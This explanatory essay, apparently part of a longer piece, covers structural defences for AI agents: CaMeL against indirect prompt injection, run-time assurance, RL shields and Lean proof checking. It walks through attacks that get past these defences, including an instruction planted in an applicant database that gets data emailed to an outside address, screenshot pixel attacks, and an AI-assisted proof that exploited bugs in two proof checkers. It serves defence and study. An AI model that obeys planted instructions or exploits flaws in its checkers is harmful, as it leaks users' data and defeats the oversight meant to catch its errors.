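Security researchers call an attack like the hidden text in the fake invoice an indirect prompt injection. Many defences train the model to ignore such text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, arranges the agent so that the text never reaches the part that decides what to do. If the firm's owner asked a CaMeL agent to pay this week's invoices, it would work like this:

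1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, finds the supplier and the amount in each, looks up the supplier's account in the firm's records and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a sum of money.
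4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, a fixed policy inspects the labels and allows or refuses the action.

The hidden text can corrupt the value that the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the email. The policies deal with the corrupted values. For example, one might refuse any payment whose account number came from an email.

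Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *SecureClaw* (2026) later found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The testers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, which may account for some of the gap.

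The policies matter as much as the separation into two models. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Guarantees for single agents don't automatically extend to a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) successfully attacked a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, without breaking any agent's own guarantee. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some applications. The first agent got the data from the second and put the summary, which carried the planted instruction, into its request to the third, which sends messages. The third agent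 treats requests from the first as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

The team also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the same vulnerability if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to have agents communicate through separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned.

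In tests of five models with 949 attacks on each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with the two channels. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in other tests. Even when a trained defence and a structural one score the same on a benchmark, only the structural one gives a reason to expect the same result against attacks outside it.

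Stronger models seem to lose less from these restrictions. On a second benchmark, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the two channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest. The restrictions make tasks harder partly because the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen.

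CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time, so they have no natural way to express a rule such as "every incident must be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that translates the agent's program into a map of every path it could take, and checks the rules against all the paths before the agent uses any tool. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. Such feedback would help an agent search for gaps in a leaky safeguard, but it is much less dangerous here because the check covers every path on the map. To keep the map finite, the method treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

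When an agent works by looking at a screen, some checks on its data have to be learned, and these are weaker. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack that alters the pixels of a screenshot. The attack got past a check that combined two models, one examining the screenshot and the other the page's underlying code, even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms.

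Information-flow defences fail when the user asks the agent to act on instructions that an attacker has written. In one AgentDojo case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a file written by the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four systems have trouble with the same few cases, which it calls the "semantic limit of information-flow defences". The plumbing firm faces this problem every day, because an invoice is a request from an outsider that the firm wants to obey. No rule about where data came from can separate a real invoice from a fake one that arrives by the same route, so the firm needs its list of suppliers to tell them apart.

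### A simple controller in reserve

Refusing a payment is nearly always safe, but a robot or an aircraft in motion can't simply refuse to act. Engineers therefore use run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more complex one is about to do something dangerous. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that operators could upgrade control software without first proving the new version correct. A learned controller can take the place of the unproven upgrade.

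Suppose the plumbing firm buys a robot cart for its warehouse. A learned controller steers it, and an ordinary program controls the brakes. The cart's top speed is 2 metres per second, and braking slows it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The program measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the cart can travel 0.2 metres between measurements. The program therefore brakes whenever an obstacle is within 2.2 metres. If it doesn't brake at one measurement, the cart will still have more than 2 metres in which to stop at the next.

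The general argument has the same form. Let R be the set of situations from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe. The machine starts in R, the switch hands control to the backup controller before the machine can leave R, and the backup controller keeps it there. The machine therefore stays safe whatever the learned controller does, so nobody has to analyse it.

The proof holds only if its assumptions about the world are true. The cart's rule assumes that the sensor works, obstacles stand still and the floor is dry. If water halves the braking force, the cart needs 4 metres to stop and could hit a shelf at about 1.4 metres per second.

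A related method protects a model during reinforcement learning, when some errors are too serious to allow even once. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed putting a "shield" between the learner and its surroundings. Engineers write down a safety rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings behave. A program then lists every situation that obeys the rule and repeatedly removes those where every available action might lead to a forbidden or removed situation, until there are none left to remove. Each remaining situation has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining situation, and the shield allows only those actions.

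The shield works from the first day of training if the simplified model includes everything that can really happen. But a learner can come to depend on its shield, as the firm's agent could on the payment program, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

Both methods also need a safe state to fall back on. The firm's payment agent has one, because it can do nothing and tell the owner. An agent halfway through moving a customer database to a new system may have nowhere safe to stop.

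### Checking proofs from an untrusted model

In mathematics, a fixed program can verify the work of an untrusted model. A formal proof sets out every step down to the basic rules of logic, usually so that a computer can check it (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Most mathematicians who use formal proofs work in Lean. Its small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). The kernel doesn't need to be as clever as whoever wrote the proof, so it can also check proofs from much more capable models.

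This arrangement saw large-scale use on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and that the three withdrawn ones did not.

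That fact alone is weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals came from a single error and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code anyway. The better reason to trust a complete formal proof is that the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before.

The kernel guarantees the theorem as someone has stated it in Lean, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. Lean would accept this as a statement but would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the one intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims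 to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

Checking the statement can be hard work. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. Even short proofs get overstated. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

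Checking a theorem by machine doesn't show that the written proof is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the text. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty argument with a different one that works. This hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written proof.

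The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. The kernel failed to check one expression, which was of a kind that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had adapted that part of the kernel's code.

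The two layers failed together even though their faults were independent. A proof that fitted both faults so exactly is unlikely to have arisen by chance, so this is a small example of search defeating independent layers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first had passed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes were found in a deliberate search rather than in anyone's mathematical work.

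Lean now includes a verified proof checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what users must still assume, mainly that set theory is consistent and that the compiler, which turns the checker into a running program, has no relevant bug. The developers also made a second version in another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to be in both compilers. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

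The same technique applies to ordinary software. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described an AI that had rewritten a widely used compression library and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. The proof doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller. The plumbing firm could have an AI write its payment program, along with a proof that no input will make it pay an account that isn't on the list. The proof would hold even if the firm didn't trust the AI, but it wouldn't show whether the right accounts are on the list.

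### What counts as an independent layer

Chemical plants have the same problem of deciding which safeguards to include in the multiplication. Their engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis, which takes one accident scenario at a time and counts only the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. The usual criteria are that a layer is:

- specific, meaning that it can prevent the harm in this scenario by itself
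- independent of whatever started the scenario and of every other layer in the count
- dependable, which normally means failing at most one time in ten
- auditable, so that people can test it and keep records of the results

Suppose hidden text in an email makes the firm's agent try to pay £900 to a fraudster whose account isn't on the list.

| Criterion | Trained classifier | Payment program | Separate bank account |
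|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes | Yes | No, because £900 is below its £3,000 limit |
| Independent | Doubtful, because it reads the same email as the agent | Yes, because it never reads email | Yes |
| Dependable | Perhaps, if it misses at most one in ten | Yes, while the list is right | Yes |
| Auditable | Partly, with new tests after each retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as a layer | No | Yes | No |

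Only one of the firm's three safeguards counts in this scenario. The classifier will still stop some frauds, but it can't contribute a factor of ten to the calculation because nobody knows how often it misses the emails that fool the agent.

The number of layers depends on the scenario. If the harm is a loss of more than £3,000, the bank account counts as a layer too. If the scenario starts with the clerk adding a fraudster to the list, the payment program no longer counts, because that has already disabled it. The bank account is then the only layer, and it also stops counting if the clerk can raise its limit. An automatic nightly top-up would have a similar effect, since it would turn the £3,000 limit into £3,000 a day.

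### Cellular barriers and their nearest safeguards

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares parts of cells with parts of agent software. For example, it pairs the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones, with labels that record where data came from. Banu claims only that the two have similar connections to their surroundings, not that they work alike inside. The comparisons in this table are looser than Banu's.

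| Barrier in the body | Nearest safeguard | Where the pairing breaks |
|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | A program that restores the approved version of a model's files if anything alters them | It also preserves any flaw that training put into the approved version |
| p53 stopping a damaged cell from dividing | A gate that holds an action until it passes a rule or a person approves it | p53 responds to damage inside the cell, while the gate checks only the action |
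| Apoptosis | Automatic shutdown of an agent after several refusals | A dead cell takes its mutations with it, but every other copy of the model keeps the flaw |
| Telomeres | A cap on spending or on the number of steps | A tumour can switch telomerase back on, but an agent can't raise a cap that the bank controls |
| Immune system | Monitoring from outside the agent | The immune system adapts to new threats, while a fixed rule stays the same until someone changes it |

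### What a rule can't cover

A rule can only check things that a program can test, such as an account number, a sum of money or the origin of a file. "Don't mislead a customer" can't be enforced this way, because no short piece of code can tell a misleading sentence from an honest one. A rule may also cover only the harms that people already know. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns that screening based on similarity to known hazards can miss new designs.

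Developers can use a trained model for the hard part, as Nikolaou and colleagues do when they have a language model turn a user's request into formal rules. A fixed program then checks those rules perfectly, but whether they are the right rules still depends on the language model.

Fixed rules can also fail together. If the payment program and the supplier list are on the same server, an intruder who controls it can change both. Programs can share faults through copied code, as Lean's kernel and lean4lean did, or because one author overlooked the same case in each. An AI that writes several of a firm's safeguards could put the same oversight into all of them, and if the agent runs on that AI, it may miss the same case too. A proof like the one for con-leche protects against programming errors, but not against a mistake about what to prove.

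The hardest cases for fixed rules are harmful actions that the agent has permission to take. It could pay a genuine supplier twice for the same job, with each payment under the £1,000 limit. The firm can add a rule against duplicate invoices, but tighter rules also block more of the agent's legitimate work. Some harms will get past any rule that still lets the agent do its job. For example, if a customer emails to ask whether a boiler that smells of gas is safe to use, the agent could reply that it is, and the message would pass checks on recipients, private data and spending.
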